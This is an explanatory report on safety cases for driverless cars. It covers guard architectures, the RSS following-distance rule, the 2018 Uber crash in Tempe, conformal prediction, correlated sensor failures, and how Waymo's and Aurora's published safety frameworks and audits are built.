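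In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) make a first attempt at a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. They concentrate on a hazard that SMIRK does not have, that of a passenger telling the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. Their hazard analysis covers nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. They used it to develop two patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

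The patterns give the argument a shape, but several claims lose the evidence that SMIRK had for them:

| Claim | Evidence for SMIRK | What changes for a model like SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises pedestrians | Detected boxes compared with true positions | Perception has no separate output to measure |
| The data cover the domain | Images that vary distance, angle and speed systematically | The inputs also include any sentence a passenger might use |
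| Unfamiliar inputs get a safe response | Test results for the autoencoder | Yu and colleagues leave the handling of uncertainty to future work |
| The whole system behaves safely | Simulated scenarios | Simulated scenarios are still possible, but now have to cover instructions too |

The loss in the first row is the most serious. One goal in SimLingo's safety case is that the model processes camera information "properly", which is much vaguer than a 7 per cent limit on misses. The commentary might mention a pedestrian, but the developer would also need evidence that she affects the driving actions. Without that, the safety case depends mostly on how the car behaves in complete simulated drives. A drive without a collision doesn't show whether the model recognised the pedestrian or happened to be slowing down for the junction.

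Instructions cause a similar problem. Yu and colleagues point out that whether an instruction is safe or dangerous depends on context, so the same sentence needs a different label depending on who is behind the car. They leave ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading instructions and inconsistent perception to later work.

### The case for making gaps explicit

Defenders of the method can reply that writing a safety case did not create any of these gaps. A company that trains a detector without AMLAS also uses data in place of a definition and chooses an acceptable miss rate, but it doesn't have to state or justify that choice. A safety case also has to include its assumptions, so a hospital or a city at least knows what to check before relying on it. The method can also succeed when the task is simple enough. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes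 an earlier safety case for a simple learned function as convincing, because the engineers could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty.

SMIRK is good evidence for this defence. Outsiders can work out that the check rejects construction workers, and that one requirement appears with two different limits, only because Borg and colleagues published their tables. Few companies would do the same. Even in this project, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who contributed what.

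But a safety case that reveals a gap improves safety only if someone notices the gap and has the authority to act on it. SMIRK's case went through formal inspections, verification by separate engineers and academic peer review. The verification concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, even though the numbers for the construction worker were in the tables.

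## Can a simple verified guard make a learned driver safe?

A developer who cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough can add a guard between it and the controls. The guard is a separate, simpler component that checks each action the learned software proposes and overrides the unsafe ones. Engineers write the guard by hand, so they can specify it, inspect it and perhaps prove it correct. Most of the safety case can then be about the guard instead of the neural network.

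*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common form of this design, called the simplex architecture. It has three parts:

1. An advanced controller, which may contain learned components, drives the car most of the time.
2. A baseline controller performs one simple manoeuvre, such as braking.
3. A decision module keeps checking a safety condition. If the condition fails, the module switches to the baseline controller, and it switches back once the condition holds again with some margin.

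The proof has to show that the decision module starts the baseline manoeuvre in time and that the manoeuvre then avoids a collision. It does not involve the learned driver, so the developer can retrain the network without redoing the proof. But a record of failure-free miles loses much of its value as evidence with every update.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that guarding the software is easier than verifying it, because a guard only has to check the situation the car is in, while verification must show that the software behaves safely in every possible situation. But they warn that the guard and its override make the system more complicated and can cause failures of their own.

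### What the guard has to perceive

The easiest machine to guard is one whose safety depends on something that ordinary instruments can measure. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace, known as a geofence. A neural network flies the aircraft, a conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. No part of this guard is learned. The guarantee is narrow, since it doesn't stop the aircraft from hitting something inside the fence, but engineers can support it with the usual methods. (No-go zones for surgical instruments use a similar idea.)

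Designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the job. A driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track, for example, may not need the sophisticated perception required to share the road.

A car in traffic is much harder to guard because the guard has to locate the other cars and the pedestrians. It usually gets their positions from learned perception, often from the same model of the surroundings that the learned driver uses. Engineers can prove that the guard applies its rules correctly to that model, but not that the model is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore class such a car as "unassuredly guarded".

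### The following-distance rule

The best-known rules for a guard in traffic are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Manheim wanted to use for his provably safe car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed them at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They turned five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited, into mathematics.

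The rule for following another car imagines a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind speeds up until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is the gap that is just large enough to avoid a collision even then:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
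|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the car behind, which has the guard | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | The most that the car behind may accelerate before it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b | The least that the car behind brakes once it responds | 4 m/s² |
| B | The most that the car in front brakes | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the car behind travels 10.25 metres before it responds and is then moving at 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

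The proof is short. The cars can't collide while the gap is larger than the safe distance, so the gap must shrink to that distance before any collision. At that moment the guard starts its response, and the formula ensures that the car stops in time. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops, and the same argument then applies again.

In heavy traffic, the guard calculates a separate limit for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest, which keeps the calculation simple. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies a version of the rules, using differential equations to model how the cars move.

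### A correct guard with the wrong speed

Suppose the car in front is doing 18 m/s, but the perception system measures 20 m/s. At the lower speed, the car in front stops sooner, in 20.25 metres, so the safe distance is about 45.1 metres. The guard still calculates 40.4 metres and lets the car behind follow nearly 5 metres too close. If the bad case then happens, the car behind hits the one in front at about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h.

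The guard in this example has no bugs, and its proof is valid. Engineers could add a margin to the distance, but choosing the right one requires a claim about how wrong the learned component's speed estimate can be. No margin helps if the perception system fails to detect the other car.

### What the rules assume about other people

The safe distance also depends on how hard the car in front can brake. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the distance rises from 40.4 to 45.4 metres, and the car behind cannot determine the other car's braking limit. A very cautious developer could set B, the assumed maximum braking of the car in front, to infinity. This treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still and raises the gap to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values. The simple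 version of the rule also assumes that the car in front never reverses.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof depends on every other road user in the scenario also keeping within set limits.

This is hardest to accept in the case of pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light at a zebra crossing while a car approaches on green. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out later and the car hits her, it is not responsible, so it can approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". But a pedestrian may be drunk or a small child. A careful human driver who sees a four-year-old alone at the kerb slows down even on a green light.

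A car that had to be prepared for anyone on any pavement to run out could hardly move. Developers can choose more cautious settings for residential streets, where the rules already give pedestrians priority. But, as with Manheim's proposal, the proof doesn't show how many people the car would hit.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the system's record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar and lidar, a laser rangefinder, produced the labels in this table:

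| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
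| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and at its maximum automatic braking of 7 m/s² it could have stopped in 29 metres. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever her label changed, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

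At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car was allowed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). By rough arithmetic, full braking from 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed below 20 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

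An RSS guard that used the same model would probably not have helped much. For most of the five seconds, the model contained an object either standing still outside the car's path or moving along the next lane, and neither calls for braking.

The Volvo had its own guard, an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the emergency braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

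These results are encouraging, but they favor Volvo because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to detect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

With both kinds of automatic braking unavailable, the operator was the only remaining guard. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Records show that it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, under which the company relied on operators without making sure they stayed alert.

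After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to brake as hard as allowed even if a collision is unavoidable, and to leave Volvo's braking system available. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but Uber made that estimate already knowing the details of the crash.

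### Simpler guards with their own sensors

The obvious way to address the failure in Tempe is to give the guard its own, simpler perception. A basic emergency-braking system with radar or lidar only has to detect that something solid is in the way, without determining whether it is a bicycle. Engineers may be able to build such a system without learned components and assure it by conventional methods.

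But emergency braking deals mainly with collisions ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. They also cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million crashes by human drivers. A guard that only brakes could also cause harm, for example by stopping suddenly for a cardboard box when a lorry is close behind.

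Defenders of simple guards reply that a guard might not need to classify the situation at all, because however an emergency arises, the car can do little in the last second except brake or swerve. This is plausible, but the guard still has to choose correctly between the two, and to leave the car alone when there is no emergency. Uber's one-second delay, which was an attempt to deal with false alarms, shows how a developer can undermine a safety function while trying to make it less disruptive.

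Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred design borrows from nuclear power stations, which have a normal control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and an emergency shutdown. In a car, a learned driver would do the normal driving. A second learned system, with different perception, would intervene early and gently. It might detect objects without classifying them and put a generous safety box around each one. At Tempe, such a system would have had no labels to change, though it would still have had to track the object correctly. The third layer would be a conventional emergency backup.

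This design is attractive because the safety case claims little for the second system, which only has to reduce how often the crude backup intervenes. The claim that the car is safe rests on the backup. The developer has to design all three layers together, or the backup will keep interrupting manoeuvres that the learned driver has correctly judged to be safe. But the argument covers only the hazards that the backup can handle. For side collisions, the car still depends on learned perception.

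Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the operational design domain into very small pieces called micro-ODDs, each with its own specialised backup. Radar and emergency braking might be enough in a traffic jam. On a motorway, the backup could use cameras that look further ahead, with conventional image processing, and adjust the car's speed. A separate detector would choose which backup to use. They think this task is simple enough that the detector might not need machine learning.

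That seems reasonable for telling a traffic jam from an open motorway. It helps less on an ordinary street, where the danger may come from one person doing something unusual. Uber had already restricted its test car to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, and its cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times.

### Why two unreliable systems may not make a reliable one

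In theory, adding a second perception system greatly reduces the number of missed pedestrians. If each system misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters (10,000 × 10,000).

The trouble is that some pedestrians are harder to detect than others. Suppose that all the misses happen in a small share of difficult encounters, such as a person in dark clothes half hidden by a bin. Suppose also that within those encounters, one system's miss has no influence on the other's. The result depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is:

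| Share of encounters that are difficult | Each system's miss rate in those | Each system's overall miss rate | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every time | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the second system adds nothing. In general, the probability that both fail is

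P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + c

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities and c is the covariance, which is positive when the same encounters tend to defeat both systems. With p₁p₂ at 1 in 100 million, even a tiny c is enough to dominate the sum.

Testing cannot determine c at this level, as Butler and Finelli found for software. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that one system's miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Showing directly, with the same confidence, that both systems miss together at most once in 100 million encounters would take about 300 million encounters without a joint miss. A test of a million encounters would leave the first two rows of the table hard to tell apart, because in either case both systems would probably miss together no more than once or twice. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore avoids most of this testing only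 if the developer assumes that the systems miss independently, which the testing was supposed to establish.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing if at least two independent subsystems detect each object. The arithmetic supports this, since 100,000 hours without a failure would give each subsystem an upper limit of about 3 failures per 100,000 hours, and squaring that rate gives about one in a billion. If the subsystems are not independent, the same data support a limit tens of thousands of times weaker.

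Bloomfield and Rushby, like Strigini, think that diverse sensors help, but that nobody can say by how much. They accept that engineers can establish modest confidence in independence and can detect when it is absent. But they see no strong reason to believe in it, because some situations are hard to interpret, and these don't seem to become much rarer as developers collect more of them.

### Guards that allow for perception errors

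Recent research takes a different approach and builds the errors of perception into the guard, as Scarbro and colleagues did in 2025 for their taxiing aircraft. The method behind their sets of possible positions is called conformal prediction. A simple version works like this:

1. The developer collects new images for which the true value is known.
2. The network estimates the value for each image, and the developer records the errors.
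3. The developer chooses a margin that would have covered, say, 95 per cent of those errors.
4. In use, the guard considers every value within that margin of the estimate.

The method guarantees that the set contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the developer chose (here 5 per cent). For the cars above, it might turn a reported speed of 20 m/s into a range of 18 to 22 m/s. The guard would then use the lowest speed, 18 m/s, and keep the correct distance of 45.1 metres.

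For a driverless car, though, 95 per cent is very low. With a camera that takes ten images a second, a set would miss the true value every two seconds on average. The developer can choose a smaller α, but useful sets with an error rate of one in a million require roughly a million calibration images.

The percentage is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the images were taken at night, the sets could contain the true value 97 per cent of the time by day and only 77 per cent at night, and the overall figure would still be 95 per cent. If the calibration images included nobody pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the 95 per cent figure would not apply to the pedestrian in Tempe.

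Wider sets also leave the guard fewer actions to permit. If the set includes positions near both edges of the taxiway, the guard may forbid turning either way. In the worst case it forbids every action, which Scarbro and colleagues call a stuck state. They deliberately allowed for stuck states. Earlier guards compared each action with the safest one available, so they always permitted something, even when the safest action was itself dangerous. An aircraft on a taxiway can respond to a stuck state by handing control to the pilot. A driverless car at speed has no such option, so its developer would need to show that stuck states are rare or that the car can handle them.

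In Scarbro and colleagues' case study, the new guard could make unsafe states less likely than a guard designed for perfect perception. But to calculate this, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each kind of perception error occurs, so the overall figure depends on how accurate that table is.

Miao and colleagues tested a similar idea for cars, without a statistical guarantee. They took 45 simulated scenarios in which a camera-based cruise control had behaved unsafely, for example in fog or rain. They then trained another network to estimate which real situations could have produced each reading from the camera software, and had the car respond to the riskiest one. This kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios, and the corrected drives took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. The guard relied on this learned network, whose estimates did not always include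 the true situation. Miao and colleagues think this may explain the other 12 failures.

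## What do the published safety cases for driverless cars claim?

Tests, proofs and guards each support part of a driverless car's safety case, and the developer has to combine them into one argument. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, have published detailed accounts of how they do this, but neither has published its full argument.

### What UL 4600 requires and leaves open

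UL 4600 is the main standard for safety cases for driverless cars. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) introduced it for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition extended it to trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires developers to write a safety case built from claims, and gives long lists of topics and problems that the case should consider. The case must cover risk analysis, testing, data and the software tools that engineers used, among other things. It must also include safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the product is in use, each with a threshold that shows when a claim no longer holds.

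The developer still makes most of the decisions about whether a particular car is safe enough. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and calls for design teams to add to the prompts. A company can therefore follow the whole standard and still write an inadequate safety case.

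The prompts help with one weakness of SMIRK's safety case, whose list of pedestrian types came from the same simulator as the images. A list from outside the development team is a better check.

Four international standards cover neighbouring ground:

- ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable.
- ISO 21448 deals with harm when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera and network mistake a pedestrian for a shadow.
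- ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, including training data and the safety argument for learned components.
- ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of an automated driving system as a whole.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the first two as insufficient for cars at level 3 and above, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

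### Waymo's top claim

Waymo's top-level claim is that its driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of unreasonable risk from ISO 26262, under which a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". No test can settle that moral question, so Waymo replaces it with acceptance criteria that its staff can check.

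The criteria cover three layers of hazards. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its sensors, such as a blind spot. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses before each release. Waymo was still directing readers to this list in September 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

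| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have dealt with them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how bad the result could be |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model of an attentive human |
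| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops or slows improperly, or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | Whether the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | All the results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, taken together |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
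| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, including whether to suspend it |

For each criterion, the safety case has to support two subclaims, that the criterion is reasonable and that Waymo has credible evidence that the car meets it. In collision avoidance testing, for example, the car has to do at least as well in each group of simulated conflicts as a computer model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. The subclaims are then that this driver is a suitable benchmark and that the simulations are good enough to show that the car matches it.

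This method counts results by group, which can hide a weakness. A car that did better than the model in 60 conflicts and worse in 10 would score better overall, even if all 10 involved children. Partly for this reason, Waymo also uses other criteria to examine single events. The collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, and Favarò and colleagues have less confidence in them for the most severe crashes.

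### Who decides whether a Waymo release is safe enough

The person in charge of each testing method writes a report and recommends a target. A committee of senior staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves the targets and the release. It can also limit the fleet's mileage, introduce the software gradually, or allow fewer miles in a city where the company is less sure of the car.

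Favarò and colleagues think the risks cannot currently all be combined into one numerical total, so the board has to judge the twelve results as a whole, without a formula. This is reasonable, since nobody knows how to add a cybersecurity weakness to a predicted crash rate. As a result, two careful boards could reach different decisions from the same reports.

Waymo uses the safety case for a separate purpose, to explain and test the methods that the board relies on. It argues that if staff apply these methods properly, the first release and every later one will be acceptably safe. This is a sensible way to handle software updates, because the argument can still hold after an update makes the old test miles less relevant. But the argument then depends mainly on the process being reliable, so Waymo needs evidence that its past predictions were accurate, for example that earlier releases crashed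 about as often as expected.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets because they want industry and regulators to agree on them later. An outsider can therefore learn that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with a human one, but not how much lower the board requires Waymo's rate to be before approving a release. Waymo has published separate studies of some of its methods and benchmarks, but not the full argument, the reasons for doubt that its staff have recorded or the list of unresolved risks.

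### Aurora's framework for trucks

Aurora uses a more traditional tree of claims. At the top, Aurora claims that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support this:

| Principle | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks |
| Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and resolves every identified safety problem that poses an unreasonable risk |
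| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy |

The last claim, that the company is trustworthy, is unusual because it depends on how managers behave when safety costs money, which engineers can't test the way they test a brake. It still belongs in the safety case because Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash in Tempe.

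Aurora has published the top four levels of this tree in a version dated January 2023. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains how engineers turn the tree into a safety case for a particular use. When a trained operator sits in the cab, the case includes claims about the operator's hiring and training and how easily the operator can take control. For a driverless truck, Aurora drops these claims and must support others instead. The company had nearly completed its first driverless case, for the route between Dallas and Houston, when it published the report.

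Much of the engineering detail in the report is evidence about what the equipment can do. For example, Aurora's long-range lidar can detect objects more than 450 metres away. A truck at 75 mph covers about 34 metres a second. If it takes one second to respond and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure for a loaded truck), it needs about 220 metres to stop. The lidar's range is twice that, which is encouraging. But the safety case also needs to show how often the whole system recognises a person in dark clothes, or a tyre lying in the lane, before the truck is 220 metres away, and this can't be worked out from the lidar's maximum range.

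The public cannot examine the lower levels of the tree or most of the evidence attached to them. Aurora lists kinds of evidence such as test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments, but these categories are broad and could include anything from a peer review by two colleagues to a year of track tests.

### Companies that have published less

Waymo (2025) said that, by publishing its twelve criteria, it had shared more detail about its safety processes than any company in the industry had before. Little in the other public documents contradicts this claim.

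Tesla, which runs a robotaxi service, appears to have published no comparable safety case or framework. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) describes a safety review board, an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and the kinds of testing behind each driverless milestone, but it doesn't connect each claim to the evidence for it. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, has arranged for outside experts to assess its safety case framework.

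A company may have a good safety case but keep it private, perhaps because it fears lawsuits or competitors. Outsiders then cannot check the argument for mistakes.

### What the audits covered

Waymo and Aurora have both paid outside firms to examine their work. Waymo (2025) reported that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance, in which staff give the car extra information in unusual situations. The auditors read policies, interviewed employees and spent several days watching the remote assistance team. They found that the safety case programme followed the international standard ISO 15026-2 and an industry guide to assessing safety cases.

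The audit of Waymo's safety case mainly covered how the company creates claims, finds evidence and manages the process. To confirm that a team set a target, had it approved and recorded the results, an auditor doesn't need to judge whether the target was strict enough. Waymo's announcement doesn't describe an independent calculation of how often the cars would crash.

Edge Case, a safety consultancy, reviewed Aurora's safety case over three months in early 2026. It examined the structure of the entire case and the evidence for a sample of claims that it chose. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with good practice and actively maintained.

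The sample limits what this result can show. Suppose a case has 400 claims, and the reviewers pick 60 at random and find good evidence for all of them. At 95 per cent confidence, nearly 20 of the 400 could still lack good evidence. Claims also differ in importance, and one unsupported claim about detecting people can matter more than many well-supported ones about paperwork. Edge Case's announcement doesn't give the size of its sample, and reviewers might sensibly pick the most important claims instead of drawing at random.

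Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on the consultancy's board. Edge Case says that he plays no part in selecting projects or deciding what the reports contain. That may well be true, but a regulator would probably want a reviewer with no such connection. Whoever does the review, systematic ways of evaluating safety cases remain underdeveloped, according to *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), even though companies have put considerable effort into writing the cases.

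### How a safety case can persuade without being sound

Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a machine is safe tend to look for, and find, evidence that it is. They may also write the case after the design is finished, when changes are expensive. Leveson would rather have engineers assume the machine is dangerous and search for ways it could hurt someone. Favarò and colleagues also cite her objection to diagrams that arrange claims in a tree, which makes each claim seem independent of the others. But in the crossing example, a wet road undermined both the braking claim and the detection claim.

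The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is the best-known example of what Leveson fears. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished the fleet's safety case only the year before. In the Nimrod Review (2009), Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had been the best chance to catch the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people responsible had wasted it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified without making this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

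Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case treated it as paperwork to confirm what everybody already believed. Developers of driverless cars could make the same mistake once they have a good road record, since a reviewer who knows that a fleet has driven millions of miles safely may not look hard for a hazard that causes one crash in a billion miles.

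The Nimrod Review also complained that auditors of safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance. That complaint partly applies to TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, though the auditors at least checked that employees followed the policies. Examining the substance matters because even a thorough process can produce a long, tidy safety case that covers the wrong hazards.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

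Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. For each important claim, the case's writers ask what would make it false or its evidence worthless. They then have to show that the defeater is wrong, change the design or the claim, or record the defeater as a remaining doubt and argue that the risk is small enough to accept. The case is finished only when they have dealt with every credible defeater they know of in one of these ways.

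Assurance 2.0 also discourages evidence that would look much the same whether the claim was true or false. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a car is safe. A safe car would pass a set of simulated drives 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one 90 per cent. A pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1, which raises the reviewer's confidence from 50 to 52 per cent. If safe cars passed a harder set just as often but only 9 per cent of dangerous cars did, a pass would multiply the odds by 11 and raise confidence to 92 per cent. In both cases the author would report that the car passed, and an author with confirmation bias has little reason to find out how often a dangerous car would pass too.

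Waymo has adopted some of these ideas. Its safety case template has columns for limitations and counter-arguments next to each argument and its evidence. In the counter-arguments column, writers must explain why they rejected the alternatives. The safety experts who write the case do not run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. Favarò and colleagues present these practices partly as a reply to Leveson.

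The columns for doubts are a good reply to the charge that the format leaves no room for them, but outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone fills them with serious doubts. The authors and reviewers all work for Waymo, and a team can reject its own counter-arguments more easily than those of a hostile expert. Using an outside reviewer doesn't guarantee serious scrutiny either, as QinetiQ showed. The process would be easier to trust if Waymo published some defeaters that its staff had failed to answer, along with what the company did about them.

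### Testing the claims in use

Safety performance indicators offer a different remedy that does not depend on the author's willingness to imagine failure. At the crossing, the claim was that the car detects a pedestrian from at least 21 metres away. Suppose the safety case allows one late detection in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet has 100,000 encounters a day. Engineers should then expect about 10 late detections a day. If they count 30 in one day, the claim is almost certainly false, because the chance of so many would otherwise be less than one in a million, and they have found this out perhaps before the car has hit anybody.

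Death counts take far longer to reveal a problem. If a company expects 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and the true rate is three times as high, the fleet has a 22 per cent chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. Developers therefore combine what Favarò and colleagues call leading indicators, such as hazardous behaviour, with lagging ones, such as collisions. Uber might have noticed a problem months before the Tempe crash if it had counted how often its software changed its label for an object.

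Aurora's framework includes the claim that the company measures and analyses such indicators and uses them to monitor safety. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring that shows whether the cars meet the metrics used to approve them. These commitments are useful, but to hold the companies to them, outsiders would need the thresholds and a record of what happened when a fleet crossed one.

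An indicator can also miss the most important failures. A count of late detections may leave out a pedestrian the car never detected, because the log may contain no record of that pedestrian. Engineers have to find such cases another way, such as by paying people to label a random sample of the recordings. Someone also has to choose the indicators in advance, so Uber could have counted label changes only if someone there had suspected that they mattered.

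### Which claims can be supported before deployment

Some claims in these safety cases rest on evidence that a company can gather before a car carries its first passenger. Others are predictions at that stage:

| Claim | Evidence before release | What only use can show |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle responds safely to known faults | Track tests; faults that engineers cause on purpose | Faults that nobody thought of |
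| The car avoids collisions in chosen conflicts | Simulation and staged tests | Whether real conflicts resemble the chosen ones |
| The car crashes less often than humans | A prediction from simulation, test driving and earlier releases | The real rate, early for minor crashes and much later for deaths |
| Remote staff help the car safely | Training, drills and audits | How they cope with a large fleet on a bad day |
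| The company finds and fixes new problems | Procedures and its past record | Whether it acts in time |

The first claim is the best supported, because carmakers have done similar work for decades. The claim about deaths has the least support before release. Favarò and colleagues accept that it will take years of use to reach high confidence in outcomes such as collisions. Waymo has more evidence for its later releases than it had for its first, because it can use the record of earlier ones, but it still has to argue that the new software is no worse.

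Limiting mileage is a sensible way to act on such a prediction. Suppose the Safety Board expects 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, but the true figure is 5. If it lets the new software drive one million miles at first, the expected number of deaths is 0.05, compared with 5 if it lets the whole fleet drive 100 million miles. A million miles is too few to measure the death rate, but it may be enough to reveal an excess of minor crashes and near misses, provided the fault that causes the deaths also causes those.

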